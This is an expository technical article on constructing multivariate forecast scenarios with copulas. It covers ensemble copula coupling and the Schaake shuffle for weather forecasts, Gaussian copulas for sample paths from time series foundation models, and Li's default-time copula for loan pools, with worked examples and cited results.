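A copula for 376 solar farms over 48 hours needed 163 million correlations, and weather forecasts can cover far more quantities. Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2013), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling*, count 900 million quantities for five weather variables on a 500 × 500 grid with ten vertical levels and 72 lead times. Nobody can estimate a full correlation matrix of that size. Weather forecasters can instead take the dependence from their original forecasts, which are already joint scenarios.

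A weather centre runs its numerical model many times, each time slightly changing the starting conditions or the treatment of the physics. Forecasters call the set of runs an ensemble and each run a member. Every member solves the equations of the atmosphere, so its temperatures, pressures and winds are consistent with each other across the map. But ensembles are usually biased and their members too close together, so the actual weather falls outside their range too often.

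Forecasters correct these faults one quantity at a time. A common method, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), gives each site a normal distribution with mean a + bx̄ and variance c + ds², where x̄ and s² are the mean and variance of the members. Forecasters choose the four constants that would have given the best forecasts over the past few weeks. This produces a well-calibrated marginal forecast for each site, but separate draws from these forecasts can put a warm town next to a cold one, a combination that no member would contain.

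### Borrowing the order of the values

Two classic methods keep the corrected marginal forecasts and take only the rank order of the values from another source. *The Schaake shuffle* (Clark, Gangopadhyay and colleagues, 2004) takes it from past observations, while ensemble copula coupling (Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting) takes it from the raw ensemble for the day being forecast. The steps are otherwise the same.

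1. Choose a template of N joint cases. In the Schaake shuffle, these are the observations on N past dates, with the same dates for every site and variable. In ensemble copula coupling, they are the N members of the raw ensemble.
2. Rank the N values of each quantity in the template from lowest to highest.
3. Take N values from each corrected marginal forecast, usually the quantiles at levels 1/(N + 1), 2/(N + 1) and so on up to N/(N + 1).
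4. Build one scenario from each case in the template. If the case has the third-lowest value at a site, the scenario gets the third-lowest quantile there.

For example, suppose a five-member ensemble forecasts temperatures at sites A and B. After correction, site A has a normal forecast with mean 15°C and standard deviation 2, and site B has one with mean 10°C and standard deviation 3. The five quantiles are 13.1, 14.1, 15.0, 15.9 and 16.9 at A, and 7.1, 8.7, 10.0, 11.3 and 12.9 at B. Ensemble copula coupling pairs them like this:

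| Member | Raw forecast, A and B | Ranks | Scenario, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1, 8.0 | 1, 1 | 13.1, 7.1 |
| 2 | 13.0, 8.3 | 3, 2 | 15.0, 8.7 |
| 3 | 12.4, 8.9 | 2, 3 | 14.1, 10.0 |
| 4 | 13.6, 9.1 | 5, 4 | 16.9, 11.3 |
| 5 | 13.3, 9.6 | 4, 5 | 15.9, 12.9 |

The scenarios are warmer and more spread out than the raw members, but member 1 is still the coldest at both sites. The Spearman coefficient is 0.8 for both the raw members and the scenarios.

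A Schaake shuffle would order the same ten quantiles by the ranks of the temperatures on five past dates. If those rank pairs were (5, 5), (1, 3), (3, 4), (2, 1) and (4, 2), the scenarios would be (16.9, 12.9), (13.1, 10.0), (15.0, 11.3), (14.1, 7.1) and (15.9, 8.7). Their Spearman coefficient is 0.5, and the largest difference between the sites is 7.2 degrees instead of 6.3.

### The template as a copula

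The ranks in a template define a copula without any formula or correlation matrix. For two sites, this empirical copula is

E(i/N, j/N) = the share of template cases with rank at most i at the first site and at most j at the second.

In the table, three of the five members have ranks of 3 or lower at both sites, so E(3/5, 3/5) is 0.6, compared with 0.36 under independence. *Multivariate discrete copulas, with applications in probabilistic weather forecasting* (Schefzik, 2015) proves a version of Sklar's theorem for such discrete distributions, so the reordered scenarios have exactly the template's copula and the corrected marginals.

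A forecaster could also sample from this copula by picking template cases at random and reading off the quantiles at their ranks. Reordering does the same but uses every case once, so the scenarios cover each marginal forecast evenly.

This is also why the number of scenarios depends on the size of the template. Fifty members give fifty scenarios, with quantiles from about 2% to 98%, so no scenario reaches a site's 1% quantile. A forecaster could draw ten values near each rank to get 500 scenarios, but those scenarios would repeat the same fifty patterns. The Schaake shuffle can produce more patterns if the record is long enough. Clark and colleagues used dates within seven days of the forecast's calendar date, from every year except the forecast's own. That window gives 15 dates a year, so fifty scenarios need four years of observations.

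A small template also contains chance correlations. Two unrelated sites typically have a rank correlation of about 0.14, positive or negative, in a 50-member template and about 0.32 in an 11-member one. Schefzik describes a comparison by Wilks in which the Schaake shuffle beat ensemble copula coupling in many but not all settings. The ensemble had only 11 members, and Schefzik expected that with a larger ensemble, ensemble copula coupling would do about as well as the shuffle.

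Researchers disagree somewhat about whether templates or correlation matrices work better with many quantities. Möller, Lenkoski and Thorarinsdottir (2012), in *Multivariate probabilistic forecasting using Bayesian model averaging and copulas*, preferred a Gaussian copula because they thought a rank template would need a great many observations in high dimensions. Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting argued a year later that parametric methods are "bound to fail" when the dimension is huge and there is no structure to exploit. Möller and colleagues tested their copula on only five variables at a time, so their results don't settle the disagreement. A template of fifty cases can't determine the dependence among millions of quantities, but each of its fifty patterns is physically plausible, whereas a matrix estimated from fifty cases would mix the patterns in random proportions.

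Flos, François and colleagues (2025), in *COBASE*, combine the two approaches. They fit a copula such as the Gaussian, draw one sample per scenario, and use only the samples' ranks to order evenly spaced quantiles. In tests on temperature in Austria and on temperature and dew point in the Netherlands, this beat ordinary sampling from the Gaussian copula and did about as well as the best templates taken from past dates or raw ensembles. Since the copula was the same, the gain over ordinary sampling came from replacing random draws with evenly spaced quantiles.

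### Zero rainfall and other ties

Ensemble members that forecast no rain are tied, so they have no natural order. Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting rank them at random. This can do harm if the correction makes rain more likely, but not if the corrected forecast is at least as likely to be dry as the raw ensemble, because all the tied members then stay dry.

Suppose the same 20 of 50 members are dry at two neighbouring sites, and the corrected forecast gives each site a 30% chance of no rain. Only the lowest 15 of the 50 quantiles are then zero, so five of the dry members must get light rain at each site. If the forecaster breaks the ties among the dry members at random, independently at each site, on average only about one member gets light rain at both. Using the same random order at both sites would give light rain to the same five members, which may be too much dependence instead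 of too little.

Past observations can leave even more ties. If 45 of the 50 dates in a Schaake template were dry and the forecast gives an 80% chance of rain, 40 scenarios will have rain, but the five wet dates determine the order of only five rain amounts. The other 35 are assigned in random order.

Möller and colleagues avoid random ranks by treating zero rainfall as a normal score somewhere below a threshold. A maximum-likelihood fit treats calm hours at a wind farm in much the same way.

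### The 2013 test over Germany

Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting tested ensemble copula coupling on the 50-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which then had a grid spacing of about 32 kilometres. They forecast the weather at the Berlin, Frankfurt and Hamburg airports from May 2010 to April 2011, correcting the forecasts of each quantity with data from the previous 30 days. For temperature and pressure, they used Bayesian model averaging, which puts a normal distribution around each corrected member and averages the distributions.

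These are the energy scores for the three airports together, 48 hours ahead. Lower is better.

| Method | Temperature | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 2.342 | 1.478 |
| Corrected separately, no reordering | 1.929 | 1.473 |
| Reordered, evenly spaced quantiles | 1.927 | 1.428 |
| Reordered, random draws | 1.945 | 1.454 |

Reordering improved the pressure score by 3% and left the temperature score almost unchanged. Pressure errors are correlated over the 250 to 400 kilometres between the three airports, but temperature errors there were nearly independent, so there was little dependence to restore. Using random draws instead of evenly spaced quantiles removed more than half of the pressure gain and made the temperature score worse than without reordering.

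This early test used three sites and one year of data. It did not include the Schaake shuffle and predated the variogram score. The benefit of reordering was easier to see at shorter distances. On a map of 1,221 grid boxes over Germany and its surroundings, separate draws gave speckled temperature fields, and reordering restored the smooth patterns of the raw ensemble members.

### Past dates and present weather

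The ordinary Schaake shuffle chooses the past dates for its template without considering the forecast weather. It chooses them the same way for a calm, foggy morning as for an approaching storm on the same calendar date, whether or not they suit the conditions.

Past observations also contain too much dependence because, like the raw output of a wind farm, they include predictable changes that the forecasts already cover. Suppose the season accounts for 64 units of temperature variance and affects two sites identically. Weather that the model predicts correctly accounts for another 12 units, with a correlation of 0.9 between the sites, and forecast errors for 4 units, with a correlation of 0.5. Observations from random dates then have a correlation of

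(64 + 0.9 × 12 + 0.5 × 4) / 80 = 0.96.

Taking dates from the same time of year removes the seasonal part and brings the correlation down to 0.80. The scenarios should have 0.5.

To get closer, a forecaster can choose past dates on which the forecast was similar. The predictable part of the weather is then nearly the same on all the chosen dates, and most of the remaining variation is forecast error. Schefzik (2015), in *A similarity-based implementation of the Schaake shuffle*, measures the difference between the current ensemble and a past one by

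Δ = √(average of (x̄ − x̄′)² + average of (s − s′)²),

where x̄ and s are the current ensemble's mean and standard deviation at a site, x̄′ and s′ are the past ensemble's, and the averages run over all sites. The template consists of the observations on the N dates with the smallest Δ.

Schefzik tested this on one-day-ahead temperature forecasts for Vienna, Bratislava and Budapest, using 3,985 days between 2003 and 2013. Each method had 50 scenarios.

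| Method | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 2.241 | 0.333 |
| Corrected separately, random pairing | 1.976 | 0.323 |
| Schaake shuffle, random dates | 1.998 | 0.300 |
| Ensemble copula coupling | 1.957 | 0.270 |
| Schaake shuffle, similar dates | 1.952 | 0.265 |

Random dates gave a worse energy score than no dependence, and rank histograms showed that the scenarios were too strongly correlated. The dates were drawn from the whole year, so this was a harsher test than drawing them from a seasonal window, as Clark and colleagues did. Similar dates gave the best scores, though only slightly better than those of ensemble copula coupling. Increasing the number of scenarios from 50 to 80 made hardly any difference.

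The similarity method needs an archive of old forecasts as well as old observations, and the forecasts should come from a model much like the present one. *A method for preferential selection of dates in the Schaake shuffle approach* (2017) avoids the need for old forecasts by choosing past dates whose observed values, taken together, have distributions similar to the corrected marginal forecasts. If the forecast is for heavy rain, the template contains wet dates, which also reduces the problem of ties. In four Californian river basins, this method improved on the ordinary Schaake shuffle for temperature, precipitation and the river flows that a hydrological model calculated from them.

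### Wrong dependence in the raw ensemble

Ensemble copula coupling responds to the current weather automatically, but it assumes that the members differ from one another in the same pattern as the real weather differs from the forecast. It also requires exchangeable members, meaning that no member differs systematically from the others. If one member always uses a version of the model that runs warm, it will rank high at every site, and the template will show a correlation that comes from the model's construction. The members of the Austrian ensemble in the COBASE study were not exchangeable, because each used a different version of the physics.

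Ben Bouallègue, Heppelmann and colleagues (2015), in *Generation of scenarios from calibrated ensemble forecasts*, found a different fault in a 20-member German ensemble. They forecast hourly wind speed 100 metres above the ground at seven stations, up to 21 hours ahead, from March to May 2013. The raw members were so close together that the correction had to spread them far apart. Small wobbles often made the raw members swap ranks from hour to hour, and widening the distribution turned those wobbles into large jumps. At high frequencies, the fluctuations in the reordered paths were about twice as large as in the observations.

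Their remedy, dual ensemble copula coupling, combines the raw ensemble with the correlation of past forecast errors.

1. Apply ordinary ensemble copula coupling.
2. For each member and hour, subtract the raw value from the reordered one. This gives a path of corrections for each member.
3. Multiply each path by the square root of the error correlation matrix, estimated from the past 45 days.
4. Add the adjusted corrections to the raw members.
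5. Rank the results and use these ranks as the template for the calibrated quantiles.

The third step weakens corrections that fluctuate from hour to hour and strengthens those that persist. For two hours with an error correlation of 0.6, the square root of the correlation matrix has 0.949 on the diagonal and 0.316 elsewhere. Corrections of +2 and −2 metres per second become +1.26 and −1.26, while corrections of +2 and +2 both become +2.53. The method takes only ranks from these adjusted paths, so the calibrated values don't change. Smoothing the scenarios directly would change them.

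The dual method produced fluctuations of about the right size. Unlike the ordinary method, it also improved on the raw ensemble's forecasts of the day's largest upward ramp. Both methods improved on the raw ensemble's forecasts of the day's mean wind speed, because jagged errors largely cancel in a mean.

This method uses one matrix for all kinds of weather. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues found that the correlation between errors an hour apart stayed between 0.6 and 0.8, and concluded that it did not depend on the weather situation. Their data covered only three spring months, which is a short record for that conclusion. The correction also has little effect when the raw ensemble already has nearly the right spread, even if its dependence is wrong.

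### Searching for a template

Lakatos (2026), in *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing*, searches for a template that would have scored well on past forecasts. The method starts with the ranks of 50 historical observations. It then picks a station at random, swaps two of its 50 ranks, and reorders all the forecasts in the training period accordingly. It keeps the swap if this lowers

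α × ES/ES₀ + (1 − α) × VS/VS₀,

where ES and VS are the average energy and variogram scores, ES₀ and VS₀ are their values for the starting template, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The search tries 50,000 swaps. It can get stuck at a template that no single swap improves, because it never accepts a swap that raises the total.

Lakatos tested three versions on 48-hour-ahead ECMWF forecasts for Germany. The first optimised the order of calibrated quantiles over 30 to 50 days in early 2016, and the second optimised the order of raw members over the whole archive from 2007. The third, the combined version, added penalties for uneven rank histograms. Each version used either a fixed template or one that the search updated daily with recent forecasts. The slowest fixed version took less than six minutes to fit, and a daily update took less than a tenth of a second.

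The tests covered April to December 2016, with 129 stations for wind speed and 69 for temperature. The strongest competitor for both variables was the version of the Schaake shuffle that matches past observations to the marginal forecasts. All the optimised versions beat it, by 1.1% to 2.0% on the energy score and 5.5% to 8.0% on the variogram score. Lakatos chose the competitors' settings, such as archive length, using the test period itself, which should have helped the competitors.

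A third test combined wind and temperature at 24 stations in a single template of 48 quantities. The competing methods used separate templates for dependence between stations and dependence between the two variables. The table gives improvements over the same Schaake shuffle.

| Method | Between stations: energy | Between stations: variogram | Between variables: energy | Between variables: variogram |
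|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised quantiles, updated daily | 3.98% | 3.69% | 1.16% | 0.93% |
| Combined version, fixed | 3.59% | 2.12% | 0.89% | 1.06% |
| Optimised raw members, fixed | 2.93% | 0.76% | −0.75% | −0.23% |
| Ensemble copula coupling | 0.67% | −0.28% | −0.26% | 0.03% |
| Dual ensemble copula coupling | 0.18% | 0.35% | −0.20% | 0.11% |
| Schaake shuffle, similar dates | −0.23% | −0.08% | 0.20% | 0.00% |
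| COBASE with a Gaussian copula | −1.06% | −0.51% | 0.11% | 0.05% |

The optimised templates have an advantage here, because the search minimises the same two scores that the table reports. Results on other measures were mixed. Lakatos also used a score based on the means and covariances of the scenarios. For temperature at the 69 stations, no optimised version significantly beat the best Schaake shuffle on that score, and some were significantly worse. No single method had the flattest rank histogram of every type.

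In a smaller experiment in the appendix, Lakatos repeated the search 20 times and compared each optimised template with one whose ranks were randomly ordered at every station, which amounts to independent sampling. The optimised templates were better by 1.1% on the energy score and 7.6% on the variogram score. In the main wind test, the same version with a fixed template beat the best Schaake shuffle by 7.8% on the variogram score, and every version beat it by between 1.1% and 1.7% on the energy score. So by these two scores, random ranks did about as well as the best template taken from historical weather.

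This seems to contradict the main comparison, in which a baseline that Lakatos describes as independent scored 9% worse than the best Schaake shuffle on the energy score and 27% worse on the variogram score. But the baseline consists of evenly spaced quantiles. If they stay in ascending order at every station, the first scenario has the lowest wind everywhere and the last has the highest, so the stations move in lockstep. The scores fit lockstep better than independence. With many equally uncertain, nearly independent quantities, lockstep scenarios raise the energy score by about 12%.

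The historical templates may have done no better than random ranks because they contained too much dependence, as in Schefzik's test with random dates. Wind errors also extend over shorter distances than pressure errors, so Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting had not expected reordering to make much difference for wind at airports hundreds of kilometres apart. The 7.6% gain over random ranks shows that the 129 stations still had some useful dependence, which the search captured with one fixed template for all kinds of weather.

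## Sample paths from time series foundation models

A time series foundation model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of series, such as electricity use, road traffic and web visits, and can forecast a new series without further training. Current examples are Chronos-2 from Amazon and TimesFM-3 from Google. A wind forecaster or weather centre can measure dependence from an archive of past forecasts and outcomes, but someone forecasting a new series with one of these models often has only the history of that series.

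Many time series foundation models return only quantiles, typically nine for each future step, from 10% to 90%. The original Chronos generated whole scenarios, called sample paths, but Perez-Diaz and colleagues note that its successors switched to quantiles, which were more accurate and much faster to compute. A user who wants the chance of crossing a threshold at any point in the forecast must therefore add the dependence between steps. If pollution has a 5% chance of exceeding the legal limit in each of the next 24 hours, the chance of at least one breach is 71% if the hours are independent and 5% if they all exceed the limit together or not at all.

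A user can still get scenarios from such a model by autoregressive sampling, which draws a value for the first step, adds it to the history, runs the model again to draw the second, and repeats this for each later step. For 100 scenarios over 48 steps, this can take 4,800 runs of the model. Errors also compound, because each run treats the values drawn so far as real history.

### One correlation from the series' own past

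Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025) run the model once and join its quantiles with a Gaussian copula (*Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*). The latent correlation between steps h and h′ is ρ^|h−h′|, where ρ is the correlation between consecutive values in the series' history. This is the exponential formula used for single wind farms, except that its one parameter is estimated from past values instead of past forecast errors.

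If ρ is 0.8, the matrix for three steps is

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Step 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Step 3 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1 |

With these correlations, the series has a 32.8% chance of staying below its median forecast at all three steps. The chance would be 12.5% if the steps were independent and 50% if they were perfectly positively correlated.

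Scores can be sampled one step at a time, without the whole matrix. The first normal score is a standard normal draw, and each later one is 0.8 times the previous score plus 0.6 times a new draw. If the draws are 1.0, −0.5 and 0.5, the scores are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.7, which correspond to quantile levels of 84.1%, 69.1% and 75.8%. Baron and colleagues interpolate between the model's quantiles, so if the 60% and 70% quantiles at the second step are 103 and 105, the scenario's value at that step is 104.8. Below the 10% quantile and above the 90% quantile, they extrapolate with an exponential curve.

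The tests covered 16 datasets of business, economic and other series, using three foundation models and 10 scenarios per series. The copula's scenarios generally matched or beat autoregressive ones on the variogram score. For daily series forecast 14 steps ahead, copula sampling was faster than autoregressive sampling by a factor of 3.7 with Chronos-Bolt, 72 with TiRex and 100 with TimesFM.

The copula's scenarios also often had a better continuous ranked probability score, which is computed separately for each step. This is evidence against autoregressive sampling but not for the copula, because sampling each step independently from the same quantiles would give the same expected score.

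In an appendix, Baron and colleagues train small neural networks to predict ρ from a series' recent values. The best one improved the variogram score on three of four test datasets. It was trained with quantiles from one foundation model but often helped about as much with quantiles from others. Training minimised the variogram score, which can fail to distinguish narrow marginals from correlation, so the network could have learned a ρ that partly compensates for faulty quantiles. According to *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), the main difficulty for such methods is that the target data provide limited evidence about both marginals and dependence.

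Neural copulas such as TACTiS-2 (2024) replace the formula with an attention-based network that represents dependence among many series and time steps. They can capture patterns that a single ρ cannot, but they have far more parameters to fit.

### Several series at once

For several series, the forecaster also needs correlations between them. The simplest extension is

R = R_series ⊗ R_time,

where R_series holds the correlations between series at the same step and R_time is the matrix above. The Kronecker product, ⊗, multiplies every correlation between series by every correlation between steps, as in the separable model for solar farms. Seven series over 96 steps have 225,456 distinct correlations, but this construction needs only 22 numbers.

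Like any separable model, it can't represent one series leading another. It also gives every series the same persistence. If three series have lag-one correlations of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.2 and the forecaster takes the median, all three get 0.6, so the sampled paths are too jagged for the first series and too smooth for the last. The correlation between two series is also the same at one step ahead as at a hundred.

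### Fourteen tasks with identical marginals

In September 2026, *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (Choi, Jang and colleagues) tested this construction on 14 forecasting tasks, including weather, air quality, COVID-19 counts and economic indicators. Each task had 3 to 28 series and a forecast horizon of 8 to 168 steps. Three foundation models, Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2, supplied the quantiles without retraining.

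The experiment separates dependence from the marginals more cleanly than most earlier comparisons. To build 100 scenarios, every method uses the same 100 values for each series and step: the quantiles at levels 0.5%, 1.5% and so on up to 99.5%. The methods differ only in how they combine those values into scenarios. The Gaussian versions draw samples from the copula and use only their ranks, as COBASE does for weather forecasts. Choi and colleagues also tried a version of the Schaake shuffle that takes its rank template from recent stretches of history.

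The table shows the average improvement over independent sampling with 100 scenarios. The last two columns use the continuous ranked probability score for the average and the maximum of all values in a scenario, after putting the series on a common scale.

| Dependence | Variogram, across steps | Variogram, across series | Energy | Average value | Maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 21.6% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 10.3% | 24.6% |
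| Series only | 0.0% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| Steps and series | 21.6% | 4.7% | 2.5% | 6.6% | 26.1% |
| Schaake shuffle | 20.1% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 5.8% | 21.3% |

Linking both steps and series improved the variogram score across steps on all 14 datasets, by 4% to 62%. The results were similar with 10 and 50 scenarios, and when the scenarios came from ordinary random draws. The gains also remained when the foundation models used the histories of all the series to forecast each one.

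Adding links between series seems to worsen the forecast of the average value, reducing the improvement from 10.3% to 6.6%, largely because of one air-quality dataset with only three forecasts per model. The score on that dataset was 98% worse than under independence. Without it, the version with both links improved this forecast by 14.6%.

The gain across series was smaller and less consistent. The score improved on 11 datasets and worsened on three: daily electricity, quarterly American economic data and weekly new COVID-19 cases, where it was 9% worse than under independence. All three had fewer than 170 past observations. The average improvement was 10.6% on the five datasets with 2,048 observations and 1.4% on the other nine. Short histories give noisy correlations, and Choi and colleagues did not shrink the matrix. But the five long datasets also contain different kinds of data from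 those in the other nine, so length may not be the only reason.

The correlations between particular pairs mattered. Giving every pair the same average correlation, or randomly reassigning the correlations among the series, worsened the variogram score across series on 12 of the 14 datasets.

The evidence that ρ needs estimating was much weaker. Setting it to 0.9 for every dataset improved the variogram score across steps by 20.3%, compared with 21.5% for the historical estimates on nearly the same set of forecasts. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.5 to 3.7 percentage points. Setting ρ to 0.5 improved the score by only 7.3%, and 0.99 improved it by 14.6%. Most of the temporal gain therefore came from assuming that neighbouring steps are strongly related, and estimating the strength in each case added little.

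### Correlation in history and in forecast errors

Choi and colleagues estimate the correlations between series by ranking each series' past values and converting the ranks to normal scores. These correlations, like those in raw wind output, include movement that a good model has already predicted. Correlations between the model's forecast errors leave that movement out.

The two kinds of correlation differ even for a series that fits the copula's formula exactly. Suppose each value is φ times the previous one plus an independent normal shock, with φ = 0.8. The historical lag-one correlation is 0.8. A perfect forecaster knows today's value, so the forecast error at any step consists only of the shocks since today. The correlation between the errors at steps j and k, with j < k, is

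φ^(k−j) √((1 − φ^(2j)) / (1 − φ^(2k))).

| | Historical copula | Actual forecast errors | Independent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, steps 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Correlation, steps 2 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Correlation, steps 1 and 3 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the three-step total | 3.39 | 3.19 | 2.17 |

The historical copula has too much correlation at the start of the forecast, but the error shrinks further ahead. This helps explain why it makes the uncertainty in the total only 6% too large, while independent sampling makes it 32% too small.

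Trends and seasons cause larger errors. If monthly sales rise steadily with independent noise around the trend, the historical ρ may be close to 1, but a model that continues the trend correctly has independent errors. Scenarios sampled with a ρ near 1 would overstate the uncertainty in a year's total by a factor of up to 3.5.

Trends also distort the correlations between series. Cumulative series never fall, so ranking the values of any two puts the dates in the same order. Apart from ties, their historical correlation is then 1, even if the series are unrelated. Two of the 14 datasets contain cumulative COVID-19 counts, and coupling the series in them improved the variogram score across series by about 3%. An improvement over independence is therefore weak evidence that the correlations are right. Choi and colleagues call the historical correlations proxies, and say the gains don't show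 that the method has found the true copula or would improve decisions.

A forecaster could instead estimate R from the PIT values of forecasts made from earlier dates in the series, which takes fairly little compute because foundation models need no retraining. But a short history allows few separate forecasts, and a public series may have been in the model's training data, which would make the model's past errors too small. Baron and colleagues acknowledge that TimesFM had been trained on one of their test collections.

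### Models that generate whole paths

Some foundation models learn the dependence themselves. *PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced one that uses flow matching. The model starts with random noise for every series and future step, and a neural network adjusts all these values together until they form a plausible future. Each new set of noise gives a new scenario. Ordinary flow matching needs tens of network runs per scenario, so Yao and colleagues trained a second network that needs only one or two. On a single graphics processor, the smaller of their two models produces 32 scenarios in about 52 milliseconds.

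They compared PathFM with quantile models on 94 tasks, using six scores. The quantile models use the copula of Baron and colleagues. Three of the scores evaluate whole paths: the energy score, the energy score of step-to-step changes, and the variogram score. The other three evaluate forecasts of the total, the maximum, and the time at which the series first exceeds its recent peak. In this table, 0 means no better than repeating the last season's values, and higher is better.

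| Forecast | Energy | Changes | Variogram | Total | Maximum | First crossing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathFM, 300 million parameters | 0.500 | 0.460 | 0.631 | 0.548 | 0.523 | 0.592 | 0.546 |
| TimesFM-3 with copula | 0.506 | 0.457 | 0.617 | 0.559 | 0.486 | 0.617 | 0.545 |
| Chronos-2 with copula | 0.493 | 0.446 | 0.608 | 0.538 | 0.472 | 0.586 | 0.527 |

PathFM led TimesFM-3 with the copula by 0.001 overall (95% interval −0.010 to 0.013). PathFM was better at maxima, and TimesFM-3 was better at totals and crossing times. When Yao and colleagues joined TimesFM-3's quantiles with a D-vine instead, the overall score was 0.536, and PathFM's lead over that method was not clearly different from zero either. PathFM clearly beat independent and lockstep sampling, which scored at most 0.492 and 0.474, respectively, with TimesFM-3.

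This near tie reflects differences in both the marginal forecasts, which are better in TimesFM-3, and the dependence between steps. To isolate the dependence, Yao and colleagues took 128 of PathFM's scenarios and recombined them into new paths, keeping the same set of values at each step. The original paths scored 0.552, the paths rearranged with the historical copula 0.532, and randomly rearranged ones 0.467. PathFM's learned dependence was therefore better than the historical copula's, by a margin well outside chance. But the historical copula, with only one correlation per series, still achieved about three quarters of PathFM's improvement over independence.

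PathFM's largest lead came when both models were given only the last 64 values of a series. It scored 0.434, and TimesFM-3 with the copula scored 0.403. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the copula's need for a long history. With 64 observations and a true lag-one correlation of 0.8, the estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.075, which is not large given how well a fixed value of 0.9 did in the September study. The marginal forecasts also had less history, so they may account for part of the difference.

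A version of the copula labelled "residual AR(1)" scored slightly below the historical one in the comparison (0.530 against 0.545 for TimesFM-3). If this version uses correlations between forecast errors, the result is evidence against preferring them. But Yao and colleagues don't explain how they computed the residuals, so the result is hard to interpret.

The choice of tails mattered about as much as the choice between some copulas. Almost every long path includes some values below the 10% quantile or above the 90% quantile. Yao and colleagues write that extrapolating the tails is generally better than cutting them off at the outer quantiles. But in their results, extrapolating helped consistently with only three of the eight kinds of dependence, including the historical copula, and hurt consistently with four, including independence. Independent paths reach the tails at scattered steps,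 so extrapolating makes the paths more jagged and their maxima more extreme.

Generating whole paths doesn't guarantee calibrated marginals either. With 512 scenarios, PathFM's 90% intervals contained 86.5% of outcomes.

### Sampled paths as inputs to another forecast

How much shared movement remains in the forecast errors depends on how well a model uses related series. In *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on artificial data where the answer was known. In one test, the target exactly copied another series after a delay of eight steps. A simple regression fitted to the same history predicted the target almost perfectly. Chronos-2 also improved greatly when given the second series, but the other four models improved little.

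When a model misses such a link, the copula should supply it. The separable copula would not, because the two series in this test are uncorrelated at the same step. In a forecast longer than eight steps, the later target values would exactly repeat earlier values of the other series, but the two would be independent in the sampled scenarios.

The same study used sampled paths when one forecast is the input to another. For example, an electricity company may forecast temperature and use the result to forecast demand. Supplying only the median temperature ignores the uncertainty in that forecast, so the demand intervals become too narrow. Choi and colleagues instead drew 100 paths for the input with the copula of Baron and colleagues, forecast the target from each path, and averaged the 100 resulting distributions.

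They tested this on three pairs of series: temperature and electricity demand, wind speed and turbine output, and customer numbers and shop sales. The table shows the coverage of 80% intervals with TimesFM-3. "Direct" means forecasting both series together from their histories, and the last column uses the input values that actually occurred.

| Target | Direct | Median input | Sampled inputs | Actual inputs |
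|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand | 71.2% | 53.2% | 66.5% | 80.3% |
| Turbine output | 71.8% | 25.5% | 72.5% | 81.7% |
| Shop sales | 83.0% | 36.9% | 78.2% | 78.3% |

Sampled inputs gave better coverage than median inputs in all 15 combinations of model and task. They typically recovered about three quarters of the coverage lost by using the median, but coverage stayed below 80% in 14 of the 15.

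Most of this recovery doesn't depend on having the right correlations. With only nine input paths, each fixed at one quantile throughout, coverage for TimesFM-3 was 64.2%, 65.7% and 72.6% on the three tasks, still far above the results for the median. The 100 sampled paths did better in 13 of the 15 combinations, but they also included values beyond the 10% and 90% quantiles, which the nine paths did not.

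Part of the remaining shortfall came from cutting off each target distribution at its outer quantiles before averaging. Extending the tails raised coverage for electricity demand from 66.5% to 69.0%. Recalibrating the input forecasts had mixed effects, and for electricity demand it lowered coverage to 60.6%. Widening the final target intervals according to earlier misses worked better. For Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2, it reduced the average gap between actual coverage and the 80% target from 8.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

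## Pooled loans and joint defaults

Investors in a pool of loans need joint scenarios, especially extreme ones, because the worst losses come when many borrowers default together. But a company usually defaults at most once, so a lender can't collect thousands of past forecast errors for it, as a forecaster can for a wind farm. The correlations have to come from something other than the borrowers' own defaults.

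The best-known method comes from *On Default Correlation* (Li, 2000), which treats a default like a death and models when it will happen. *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014), a history of these models, traces Li's idea to actuaries who used copulas to price pensions for married couples, since one spouse's death makes the other's more likely.

### Sampling default times

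Li's method has four steps.

1. For each borrower, derive a distribution for the time until default from market prices. If a company's bonds pay 3 percentage points of extra interest and investors expect to recover half their money after a default, the implied default rate is about 6% a year.
2. Join these distributions with a Gaussian copula. Li sets the latent correlation between two companies equal to the correlation between the values of their assets, as in CreditMetrics, a risk system from the bank J.P. Morgan.
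3. Sample a default time for every borrower, using the usual algorithm for a Gaussian copula.
4. Work out what the contract would pay in each scenario, discount the payments to today and average them.

For example, if a borrower has a constant default rate of 10% a year, a normal score of −1 means a default after 1.7 years.

Li used the method to value a contract that pays one dollar when the first of five such borrowers defaults, if that happens within two years. With an interest rate of 10%, the contract is worth 58 cents if the borrowers are independent and 16 cents if they are perfectly correlated. The value is lower with perfect correlation because five borrowers who always default together are no more likely to trigger a payment than one. In slides from December 2000, *The Valuation of Basket Credit Derivatives*, Li extended the approach to securities backed by pools of bonds and loans.

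Neither input is a forecast in the sense of the earlier cases. Market prices partly reflect investors' dislike of risk, so the default probabilities they imply need not match observed frequencies. Nobody can directly observe the value of a company's assets. A companion article, *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014), reports that in the late 1990s banks often used correlations between share prices instead, and quotes a textbook's objection that this had "no theoretical justification".

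### One common factor

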